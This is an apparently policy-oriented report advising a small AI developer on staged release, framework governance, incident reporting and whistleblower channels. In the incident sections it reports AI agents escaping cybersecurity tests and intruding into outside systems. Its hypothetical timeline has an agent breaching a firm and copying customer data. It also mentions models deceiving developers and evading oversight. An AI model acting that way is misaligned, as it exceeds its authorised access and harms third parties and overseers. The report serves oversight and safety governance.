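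The developer can also release a model in steps. The example company already sells hosting, so it could offer a new model only through its own servers for three months, watch how people use it and then decide whether to release the weights. Some customers would dislike the wait, and a competitor might publish first. But the company can withdraw the model only until it releases the weights.

A lower limit for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the model makes sense because other people can improve the model after its weights are released. For example, the company could promise to publish weights only if the model completes no more than 20% of the tasks in its cyberattack test, and to offer a model that scores between 20% and 30% only through its monitored service. The test should include an attempt to fine-tune the model for attacks, since some downloaders will try that.

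METR's longer template calls for strong protection against the theft of weights only if no open-weight model is more capable. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one they could download. An open-weight developer like the example company could therefore spend less on securing its unreleased weights, unless the model is unusually good at something dangerous.

### Building on someone else's model

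A company that fine-tunes another developer's model may cross a threshold on its first day without having done anything risky, because METR's tests apply to the finished model and most of that model's abilities may come from the original. It is more useful for the company to ask how much its own training has added.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can check whether it has made the model more dangerous by running the hazard tests on both the original and the modified model, with refusals removed from both. Suppose the original completes 18% of the cyberattack tasks. If the modified model completes 19% after training on legal documents, the fine-tuning probably hasn't changed the risk meaningfully. If it completes 31% after training on working exploits, the company has created a more dangerous model than the one anyone could already download. A framework could require a full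 evaluation whenever fine-tuning raises a hazard score by more than five percentage points.

The company should also ask whether the original developer used special biological or chemical data, since METR's condition on training data would cover that too. If the original developer won't say, the company should run the biology tests even if its own data has nothing to do with biology. It should also test whether the modified model still refuses harmful requests, because fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken refusals.

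### What four smaller developers published

Magic, NAVER, G42 and Cohere have all published safety frameworks. None of them was publicly known in January 2026 to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so on the public record all four are small by compute. But NAVER runs South Korea's leading search engine and has revenue of billions of dollars a year, and G42 is a large technology group in Abu Dhabi. Magic and Cohere are startups and are probably small by revenue as well.

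In the assessment that Stelling and colleagues wrote for the non-profit SaferAI, G42 scored 24% overall, Magic 11%, NAVER 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so that score deserves some caution. Among the larger companies, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. Six other companies that had promised frameworks at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published any.

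| Company | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | A management risk committee, yearly outside audits and anonymous reporting | No firm commitment to share test results |
| Magic | Numerical thresholds and quarterly tests | Few rules about who checks management's decisions |
| NAVER (2024 version) | Tests every three months, with final decisions by the board | No method for deciding which risks to include |
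| Cohere | A clear method for ranking risks by likelihood and severity | No capability thresholds |

Magic's approach is the closest to METR's template. The company uses numerical indicators to decide when a risk needs attention, and its board must approve changes to the benchmarks, with advice from outside experts. This requirement makes it harder for the company to quietly replace a test that its next model would fail. Stelling and colleagues gave Magic only 25% for its numerical thresholds, but no company scored higher on that criterion.

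G42 put more of its effort into governance. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board receives detailed test results at least every six months. A company of 60 people couldn't fill those four posts, but it could give the same duties to existing staff. G42 also specifies which attackers its security should stop at each level of model ability, but it doesn't detail safeguards against misuse for the highest level.

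Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously, arguing that research on these dangers is still immature. Giving a reason for leaving out a risk is better than ignoring it, which is what most of the twelve companies did. But Cohere doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. A smaller company that excludes a risk could do this in one sentence, such as a promise to reconsider if its model passes a particular test.

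NAVER's safety framework changed a lot in two years. In the first version, NAVER (2024) divided the dangers into loss of control over AI systems and misuse. It aimed to test its most advanced models for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and suggested using compute to judge the increase. For misuse, it sorted systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards. It would not deploy a system that had both a special purpose, such as biochemical weapons, and a high need for safeguards.

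NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on July 7, focuses mainly on services rather than models. NAVER explains that its products now combine several models, some from other developers, and that the same model can carry different risks in different services. The framework protects users, the wider public and the AI service ecosystem from threats to life, economic loss and unjust discrimination. NAVER gives the closest attention to services in areas that South Korea's new AI law treats as high-impact. It also set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026 to support the teams that run its services, but the board still makes the final decisions.

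The new version is probably more useful to a company that builds products on other developers' models, but it is harder for outsiders to check. It has no three-month schedule, sixfold trigger or scale for loss of control, and NAVER doesn't say whether the earlier commitments still apply. Under the 2024 version, NAVER would not deploy a system in the highest risk category, whereas the new version calls for an impact assessment before launch and continued testing afterward. NAVER may still block dangerous services after such an assessment, but it no longer promises to do so.

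The 10% score applies to the 2024 version. Stelling and colleagues finished scoring before February 2026, so anyone who wants to copy the Magic, G42 or Cohere framework should first look for a newer version. A company that revises its own framework can avoid NAVER's ambiguity by listing what it has added, changed and dropped. METR's pre-frontier template includes such a list and links to the earlier versions.

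### Which improvements are cheap

No company in the assessment came close to using all the good ideas its competitors had already published. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework that combined the best available answer to each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. The table shows the same comparison for each of the four areas, which count equally.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median | Gap in percentage points |
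|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out such practices long ago, so AI companies only have to adopt them. There is less to copy in risk analysis, because nobody has yet worked out how to do some of it.

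This should favour small companies, because many governance practices require little more than staff time. The calculation below shows how much they could raise a startup's score, using Magic as an example. It gives Magic the best score that any company achieved on each of seven governance criteria, uses the assessment's own weights, and assumes no extra testing.

| Addition to the framework | Company with the best score | Magic's score | Best score | Points added overall |
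|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | OpenAI and NAVER | 10% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Management risk committee | G42 | 0% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Named owner for each risk | Microsoft | 0% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Plan for responding to incidents | NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 0.8 |
| Protected way for staff to raise concerns | Anthropic and G42 | 0% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Regular risk reports to management and the board | Anthropic and OpenAI | 10% | 75% | 0.5 |
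| Public description of who decides what | Microsoft | 10% | 90% | 0.3 |

Together, the seven changes would raise Magic's score from 11% to 18%, level with the median. None of them needs a specialist tester. If the example company set up a four-person risk committee that met for an hour each month, the meetings would take 48 hours of staff time a year. At a full cost of $250,000 per employee, or about $125 an hour, that comes to $6,000. A yearly outside audit as thorough as G42's would add another two points to Magic's score, but the company would have to pay the auditor.

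A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer company, because a company can set up a committee that never delays a release. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may have something to learn from them, or, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises when they are under less pressure to keep them.

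Small companies also have trouble separating the people who judge a risk from the people who profit from taking it. At the example company, the four committee members might be the same executives who want to launch the model. One outside director with the right to see test results before release and have any objection recorded would probably do more good than a larger committee of insiders.

The easiest improvement to write is a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, for which all twelve companies scored zero. The example company could write that any evaluator it hires may publish its conclusions without the company's approval, apart from details that would help an attacker. The company would then have to accept an unfavourable report if an evaluator published one.

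Governance can't replace the tests, however. The example company could adopt all seven changes and still not know whether its model can help someone make a weapon. If its budget is small, it should make the governance changes with staff time and spend the money testing for the hazard that its training data makes most likely. If the model was trained on working exploits, the company should pay for a serious test of whether it can help with cyberattacks before paying for an audit.

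## Setting up incident reporting

Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks can cause a security incident. In 2026 several developers found that AI agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. A company that runs such tests, or whose customers use its model as an agent, should decide in advance what counts as an incident, who handles it and whom to tell.

### Definitions and deadlines in California and the EU

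The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts loss of control of a frontier model, and tampering with or theft of its weights, as critical safety incidents only if someone is killed or injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Only a model's deception of its developer can count without any harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, after industry objected to the bill, legislators narrowed some categories in an earlier draft to events that result in harm.

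Property damage alone is reportable only above $1 billion. If an agent breaks into a business and causes $10 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer probably has nothing to report unless the agent also deceived the developer.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, under Article 55 of the AI Act, and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, under Article 73. The European Commission (2025) kept the two apart in its draft guidance on Article 73. Under the act, a serious incident can be the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's list, but it also leaves out near misses.

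The table compares the deadlines. Latham & Watkins describes those for high-risk systems. Those for general-purpose models come from the EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the act.

| | California SB 53 | EU code, models with systemic risk | EU Article 73, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest deadline | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
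| Death | 15 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Other serious harm | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the EU code applies once a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, so a developer can't wait for proof before reporting.

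The example company's current model falls under none of these rules, but California may widen its own. In September 2026, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out on November 18. They would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They aren't law, and legislators can't introduce bills until December 7. But the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, so companies below today's thresholds have reason to follow the bills closely.

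### How the 2026 incidents came to light

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, which had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had therefore detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

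In another case, OpenAI knew what had happened and decided not to disclose it. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, which Reuters reported in September. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The problem was one of definition, because the company had a category for security breaches but none for unauthorised actions by agents that fell short of a breach.

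Meta blamed another case on a testing contractor's misconfiguration. The contractor's role may matter when the two companies settle who pays, but it makes no difference to the organisation whose system the agent entered. A contractor may also be the first to learn of the problem and hold the only logs.

Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic cyber controls could have stopped many of these incidents, so prevention may be fairly cheap for a small company.

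### What to copy and what to widen

The example company can copy SB 53's form almost unchanged. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company can also copy the 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the option to amend a report later, so that it can report before it knows everything. For a longer form, it can use the European Commission's template of November 4, 2025, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

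It should not copy the definition. SB 53's covers only frontier models, so read literally, nothing that happens to the example company's model could ever qualify. A wider definition might read:

"An incident is any event in which a model we built, host or test acts without permission, evades monitoring, leaks unreleased weights or gives someone real help in causing serious harm. An event counts even if a safeguard stopped it, and no matter whether we, a contractor or a customer made the mistake."

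A definition of "incident" that includes near misses would have covered the wiki takeover and a contractor's misconfigured test, and there is some precedent for one. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's draft guidance treats an "incident" as a deviation in how a system performs, particularly one with actual or potential negative consequences. OpenAI's new disclosure framework, published in September 2026, doesn't require harm either. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

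A definition can also be too wide. If every wrong answer counts as an incident, the staff of a 60-person company will soon stop reading the log. Errors belong in the bug tracker unless the model hid them or they could have seriously hurt someone.

### The procedure, from detection to follow-up

To detect incidents, a company needs to start keeping records before anything goes wrong. During tests of agents, it should log every outgoing connection and compare it with a list of permitted addresses. It also needs a public email address for safety reports, which someone should check daily, because the victim may notice an incident before the company does. For an open-weight model, the email address should be in the model card, since the company can't see what happens on other people's machines. Contracts with testers should require them to report anything unusual within 24 hours.

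The next step is to copy the logs, model version, prompts and test settings to storage that the test team can't alter. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that the early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer learns of it.

Containment is the third step in the written procedure, but it moves to first if harm is continuing. Cutting the network connection is usually better than shutting the machines down, because a shutdown can erase data in memory. The company can suspend a hosted model within minutes. If the problem is in published weights, it can only warn users, release a corrected version and ask the sites distributing the old one to remove it.

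The incident lead then grades the event. The grades and deadlines below are one possible scheme for the example company.

| Grade | Example | Whom to tell, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | A firewall blocks an agent's attempt to leave the test network | Internal log the same day; other developers in a quarterly summary |
| 2. Breach without known harm | An agent enters an outside system but takes and changes nothing | The system's owner within 24 hours; the state within 48 hours; the public within 12 business days |
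| 3. Harm or continuing danger | An agent copies or damages data, or a criminal is using the model in an attack | Affected parties at once; police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk; then as for grade 2 |

If the lead can't decide between two grades, the lead should use the higher one until the evidence supports the lower. The person who decides whom to tell should not be the person who ran the test. OpenAI lets any employee flag a case, and an employee who loses the argument over disclosure can take it to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving outside parties take longer, though it may issue an early notice. A small company could adopt the same schedule, but it should never make the owner of an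 affected system wait for the public version.

The first report should separate what the company knows from what it suspects, and give the time of the next update. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers must also keep the reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. After the repair, someone outside the test team should repeat the conditions of the incident and confirm that the new safeguard stops it.

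### Who accepts voluntary reports

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is the clearest choice of government body to report to. Its portal takes confidential reports from frontier developers and members of the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the example company can file as a member of the public. The office must review frontier developers' reports but "may" review the others, so a small company could get no response.

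The confidentiality is also limited. SB 53's exemption from public-records requests covers only "a report of a critical safety incident", so a journalist could argue that it doesn't apply to a near miss with a small model. The state can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The company should mark its trade secrets and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

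| Recipient | Accepts a report from the example company? | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, through the public portal | Confidential filing, but the public-records exemption may not cover events outside SB 53's definition |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Ask first | Agree terms in writing; federal records law exempts confidential business information |
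| EU AI Office | Ask first; the duty to report applies only to models with systemic risk | The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, from anyone | None for the incident, which becomes public; the submitter can stay anonymous |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Yes, from any organisation | MITRE anonymises reports before sharing them with members |
| Affected third parties | Yes | Only what they agree to |

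CAISI works with developers through voluntary testing agreements, and a company without one has no obvious way to work with it. Even OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was still working on proposed mechanisms for reporting incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. For near misses, the best fit is probably the scheme run by MITRE, a non-profit that manages research centres for the federal government. It comes closest to letting a company warn others anonymously.

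These reports do not replace legal duties that apply to companies of every size. If an incident exposes personal data, privacy law may require a separate notice, and a customer's contract may set a shorter deadline.

### What aviation shows about sharing near misses

The Aviation Safety Reporting System exists because news of one airline's near miss didn't reach the others. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure near Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

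The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, expecting pilots to be more open with an agency that couldn't suspend their licences. NASA's analysts read each report, call the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove the name. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

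Two million reports are good evidence that people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so. They don't show how many crashes the system has prevented, which nobody can count directly, or how common each mistake is, because some pilots report and others don't. OpenAI gave the same warning about its own six published cases, according to CNA.

The gain for AI developers could be similar. Several may use the same testing contractor or software, so one company's warning about a misconfigured test network could prevent the same failure elsewhere. But most of that gain goes to other companies, while the company that reports bears the burden. Aviation dealt with this by offering pilots a waiver in return for reporting. No AI regulator offers an equivalent, and anonymity is harder to keep because a few technical details may identify a company that has only one model.

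The legal risk of disclosure became clearer on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR, so openness seems to have hurt the company. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing the state's investigation. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had made public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It is too early to tell whether disclosing more would have helped OpenAI or hurt it. The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice. SB 53 has no such statement, and a plaintiff may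 be able to obtain the company's own copy of a report anyway.

The case for reporting is strongest when an incident has a victim. Hugging Face found the July intrusion by itself, and OpenAI acknowledged another, at the software repository RubyGems, only after others had made it public. A company whose incident affects someone else can rarely keep it quiet for long, so in practice it chooses between telling the victim and letting the victim find out. If a near miss leaves no trace outside the company, publishing it under the company's name brings publicity and legal risk for little direct return, so an anonymised report to a shared scheme is the better choice for most small companies.

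### A worked timeline

Suppose the example company hires a contractor to test its new agent's hacking ability on a closed network. The contractor leaves an internet connection open, and the agent gets into a Dutch logistics firm's server.

| Date (2027) | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 22:10 | The agent enters the outside server. Nobody notices. |
| Wednesday, March 3, 09:20 | An engineer checks the overnight log and finds an address that isn't on the permitted list. The company counts its deadlines from this moment. |
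| 09:30 | The engineer disconnects the test network, leaves the machines running and copies the logs. The contractor agrees to preserve its own. |
| 11:00 | The incident lead finds no sign of harm and assigns grade 2. |
| 13:00 | The lead phones the logistics firm, then confirms in writing the times, the server involved and what is still unknown. |
| Thursday, March 4, 15:00 | The logs show that the agent copied a file with 300 customers' names and addresses. The lead raises the grade to 3 and tells the firm immediately. |
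| Friday, March 5, 09:00 | The company files a report through California's public portal, within 48 hours of discovery. |
| Thursday, March 11 | It publishes a short notice, six business days after discovery, without naming the firm. |
| Friday, March 19 | The repair passes its test. The company publishes a full account and sends MITRE an anonymised version. |
| Friday, April 2 | It updates the firm and the state, four weeks after its first report to the state. |
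| Tuesday, May 18 | Last day for the final report, 60 days after the repair. |

SB 53 would not have required any of this, even from OpenAI, because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer. If the company had adopted the law's 15-day deadline, it could have waited until March 18 to tell anyone. By then the logistics firm would have gone two weeks without knowing that someone else held its customers' data.

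European privacy law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm's 72 hours would probably start with the call on March 4 and end on Sunday afternoon, so the firm needs the facts quickly. The company should lock its copy of the file and keep it until the firm agrees to its deletion, because the copy is also the evidence of what the agent took.

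If the work takes 100 hours of staff time at $125 an hour and 10 hours of an outside lawyer's time at $600 an hour, the response costs $18,500, or about 0.1% of the company's yearly revenue. That excludes any compensation to the logistics firm. Blocking all outgoing connections before the test began would have taken the contractor perhaps an hour.

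## Setting up a whistleblower channel

In the Dutch logistics firm example, the engineer who spotted the unfamiliar address told the incident lead, who told the victim. A whistleblower channel is for cases where the lead or the chief executive would prefer not to tell anyone.

### The rules in SB 53

SB 53 bans retaliation against frontier developers' "covered employees", the staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, the ban protects them when they report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

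An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous channel and share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. OpenAI was the only company publicly known to have these duties in January 2026, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI.

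### Who and what the act leaves out

The definition of a covered employee is unclear. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Employees who aren't covered are still protected if they report a violation of SB 53, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law.

The act does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors from its protections among the amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

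Outside evaluators are in a similar position. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, an opinion article for the news site Transformer, Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protection for evaluation organisations at the last minute. If a company ignores an evaluator's warning, a non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop the evaluator from taking it to a regulator or the public. Koch has a stake in the issue as founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger protection, but LawAI found the same gap.

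LawAI also criticises the act's high threshold for harm. A risk of 49 deaths falls below its definition of a catastrophe, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. The act doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation, so someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could be identified and have no claim under the act.

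A below-threshold developer can avoid all of these gaps because it writes its own policy. Its staff may also have some legal protection already.

### Protection that already applies at smaller companies

The table below covers the main laws. LawAI describes the state rules, and *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) discusses the two federal ones. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes the European duty to set up a channel.

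| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry, but not contractors | Suspected violations of law, inside the company or to the government |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and some contractors | Also substantial dangers to public health or safety |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Shareholder fraud |
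| Federal contractor law | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Wrongdoing in the federal work, and substantial dangers to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors and others who work with the organisation | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act |

The example company's staff would therefore have more protection in New York than in California. In California, an engineer who reports a skipped biology test may have no protection, because skipping a voluntary test usually breaks no law. But if the company had told customers that it tests every model, the engineer could argue that the statement was deceptive and so the report was about a legal violation. Publishing a safety framework may give staff some protection for the same reason.

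The EU directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up an internal channel. A 60-person developer in Berlin must have one, but the same company in California with no European subsidiary does not need one. Organisations must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months after that, say what they have done about it. The directive also lets companies with 50 to 249 staff share the people who receive and investigate reports.

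In the US, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the gaps, but it has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it on May 15, 2025, and it went to the committee responsible for labour law (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5. A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026), and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by then.

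The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Neither Legal 500 nor Gitau and colleagues mentions a minimum company size, so the bill would probably cover the example company if Congress revived it. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to a condition that the company must also have failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. An employer could cite almost any response, however weak, to argue that the employee had no protection.

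### When only four people know

Anonymity depends on how many people could have made the report. If only four people at the example company knew that someone had skipped a test, and one of them recently objected in a meeting, the founder can probably guess who reported it. LawAI expects that even large developers will often be able to work out who made an internal report, especially if only a few employees are allowed to use the channel.

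A company can enlarge the group of people who could have made a report by letting more employees see the facts. Suppose a company keeps a release checklist that all 60 employees can read, showing which tests its framework requires, who ran them and when. Everyone can then see a missing entry, so a report about it could have come from any of them. The checklist can leave out the dangerous details of the tests, so sharing it adds little security risk.

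Routine checks can also conceal that someone has made a report. The company could have an outsider compare the checklist with the test logs before every release and once a quarter. If an engineer privately tells the outsider that a result looks false, the outsider can ask for the underlying log as part of the next check, and the founder will see a routine request. This works only if the outsider makes similar requests when nobody has complained, and it can't conceal a report about a private conversation between two people.

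For some reports, no technique will conceal the source. The company then has to rely on confidentiality, where the recipient knows the source's name and keeps it secret, and on a ban on retaliation that protects the source even if the founder correctly guesses who it is.

### Choosing who receives reports

At a large company, a report about one executive can go to another. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic sends reports about its safety framework to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if the report concerns that officer. At a company of 60 people, every such route may lead to the founder, so the company needs at least one route to someone outside the management team.

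| Recipient | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyer or ombudsperson | Keeps the reporter's name from management and can question the reporter | The company pays for the service and could replace the person |
| Board member with no executive role | Can ask for documents and challenge the founder | May be a friend of the founder or an investor who wants the launch |
| Shared reporting service | Lets an anonymous reporter exchange messages with the investigator | Passes the report on to someone else to investigate |
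| Regulator | Is independent of the company | May lack the power or expertise to act, and the law may not protect the reporter |

A lawyer who receives whistleblower reports normally owes a duty to the company that pays them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its channel through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Hiring an outside lawyer doesn't fully solve this, because the company is still the client and the founder may ask for the lawyer's notes. The engagement letter should bar the lawyer from giving whistleblowers' names to anyone at the company, and require the lawyer to send reports to a named board member and to tell whistleblowers that they are not the lawyer's clients and may want their own legal advice.

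A board member has more power than a lawyer but may have less independence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of criteria for rating AI companies, includes a useful test of whether the people who handle reports can start an investigation of senior management on their own and hire outside experts without approval. The example company could meet this test by giving the board member $15,000 a year to spend on investigations. If the founder controls enough votes to remove the board member, the company should at least promise to tell all staff about any removal and the reason for it.

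Large companies commonly use shared reporting services. NAVEX, the vendor whose tool Anthropic uses for anonymous reports, supplies systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. A tool like this keeps employees from being recognised by their email address or voice, but they can still be easy to identify if only four people could have raised the concern. Someone who understands AI also still has to judge whether the concern is serious.

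A regulator is the best recipient if the founder has ignored a report or is hiding a violation. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that refers calls to the appropriate authority, and the EU's AI Office has opened its own channel. But LawAI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act when no law has been broken. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of staff at frontier laboratories in which no respondent had much confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded.

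The example company would do best to use both an outside lawyer and a board member, since the lawyer can keep the reporter's name confidential and the board member can make the founder respond. Employees should be free to go to a regulator at any time, without reporting internally first. A shared service is optional for a company this size.

If the lawyer charges $600 an hour and spends ten hours setting up the channel, one hour a month on routine checks, and 20 hours handling one report a year, the first year costs $25,200, or about 0.13% of the company's revenue. That is more than a mailbox costs, but much less than a single outside evaluation.

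### Writing the policy

The example company should first decide what people may report. The definition in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* is a better model than SB 53's. It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. The example company should add breaches of its own safety framework, false statements about testing, and attempts to hide an incident. Complaints about pay or a rude manager should have a separate route, so that safety reports don't get lost among them.

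OpenAI's policy also covers members of its extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to it. A small company has good reason to do the same, because it may depend on contractors for its most important tests. Its policy should also cover former staff and outside evaluators, and its contracts with them should include the same protection. Good faith should be enough both to use the channel and to be protected from retaliation, which avoids the mismatch in SB 53.

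The deadlines can come from existing law. The recipient acknowledges a report within seven days, updates the reporter every month, as SB 53 requires of large developers, and gives a final answer within three months. These deadlines are too slow for a report that arrives two days before a release, so the board member should be able to delay the release while someone checks the claim. The delay should be limited to five working days so that a mistaken report can't hold up a release for months.

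The company should put its ban on retaliation in a signed agreement, not just in the staff handbook. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and handbooks often state that they are not contracts. The agreement should adopt SB 53's burden of proof for any dispute and name the less obvious forms of retaliation, such as cancelling equity, withdrawing support for a visa or giving a bad reference.

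Gitau and colleagues want federal law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. A small company can adapt this idea without identifying the reporter. For 90 days after a report, the board member would have to approve the dismissal or demotion of anyone who could have made it. In the skipped-test example, the rule would protect all four people, so nobody would have to admit to writing the report.

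Confidentiality and severance agreements also need exceptions. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law gave him little protection. A startup often pays its staff largely in equity, so a similar clause could silence almost everyone who leaves. The exception might read:

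"Nothing in this agreement stops you from reporting a safety concern to the company's outside recipient, its board or a public authority. The company will not reduce or cancel your equity because you did so."

The law already bars companies from blocking some reports. California employers may not adopt policies that prevent staff from reporting violations of law, as LawAI notes in comments on the state's frontier AI report. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids agreements that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, which has enforced the rule against privately held companies.

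The company has more freedom to set its own rules on public statements, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect. It could let staff say publicly that it skipped a required test if they have reported this both internally and to a regulator and had no response from either, while still forbidding them to publish unreleased weights or instructions for an attack.

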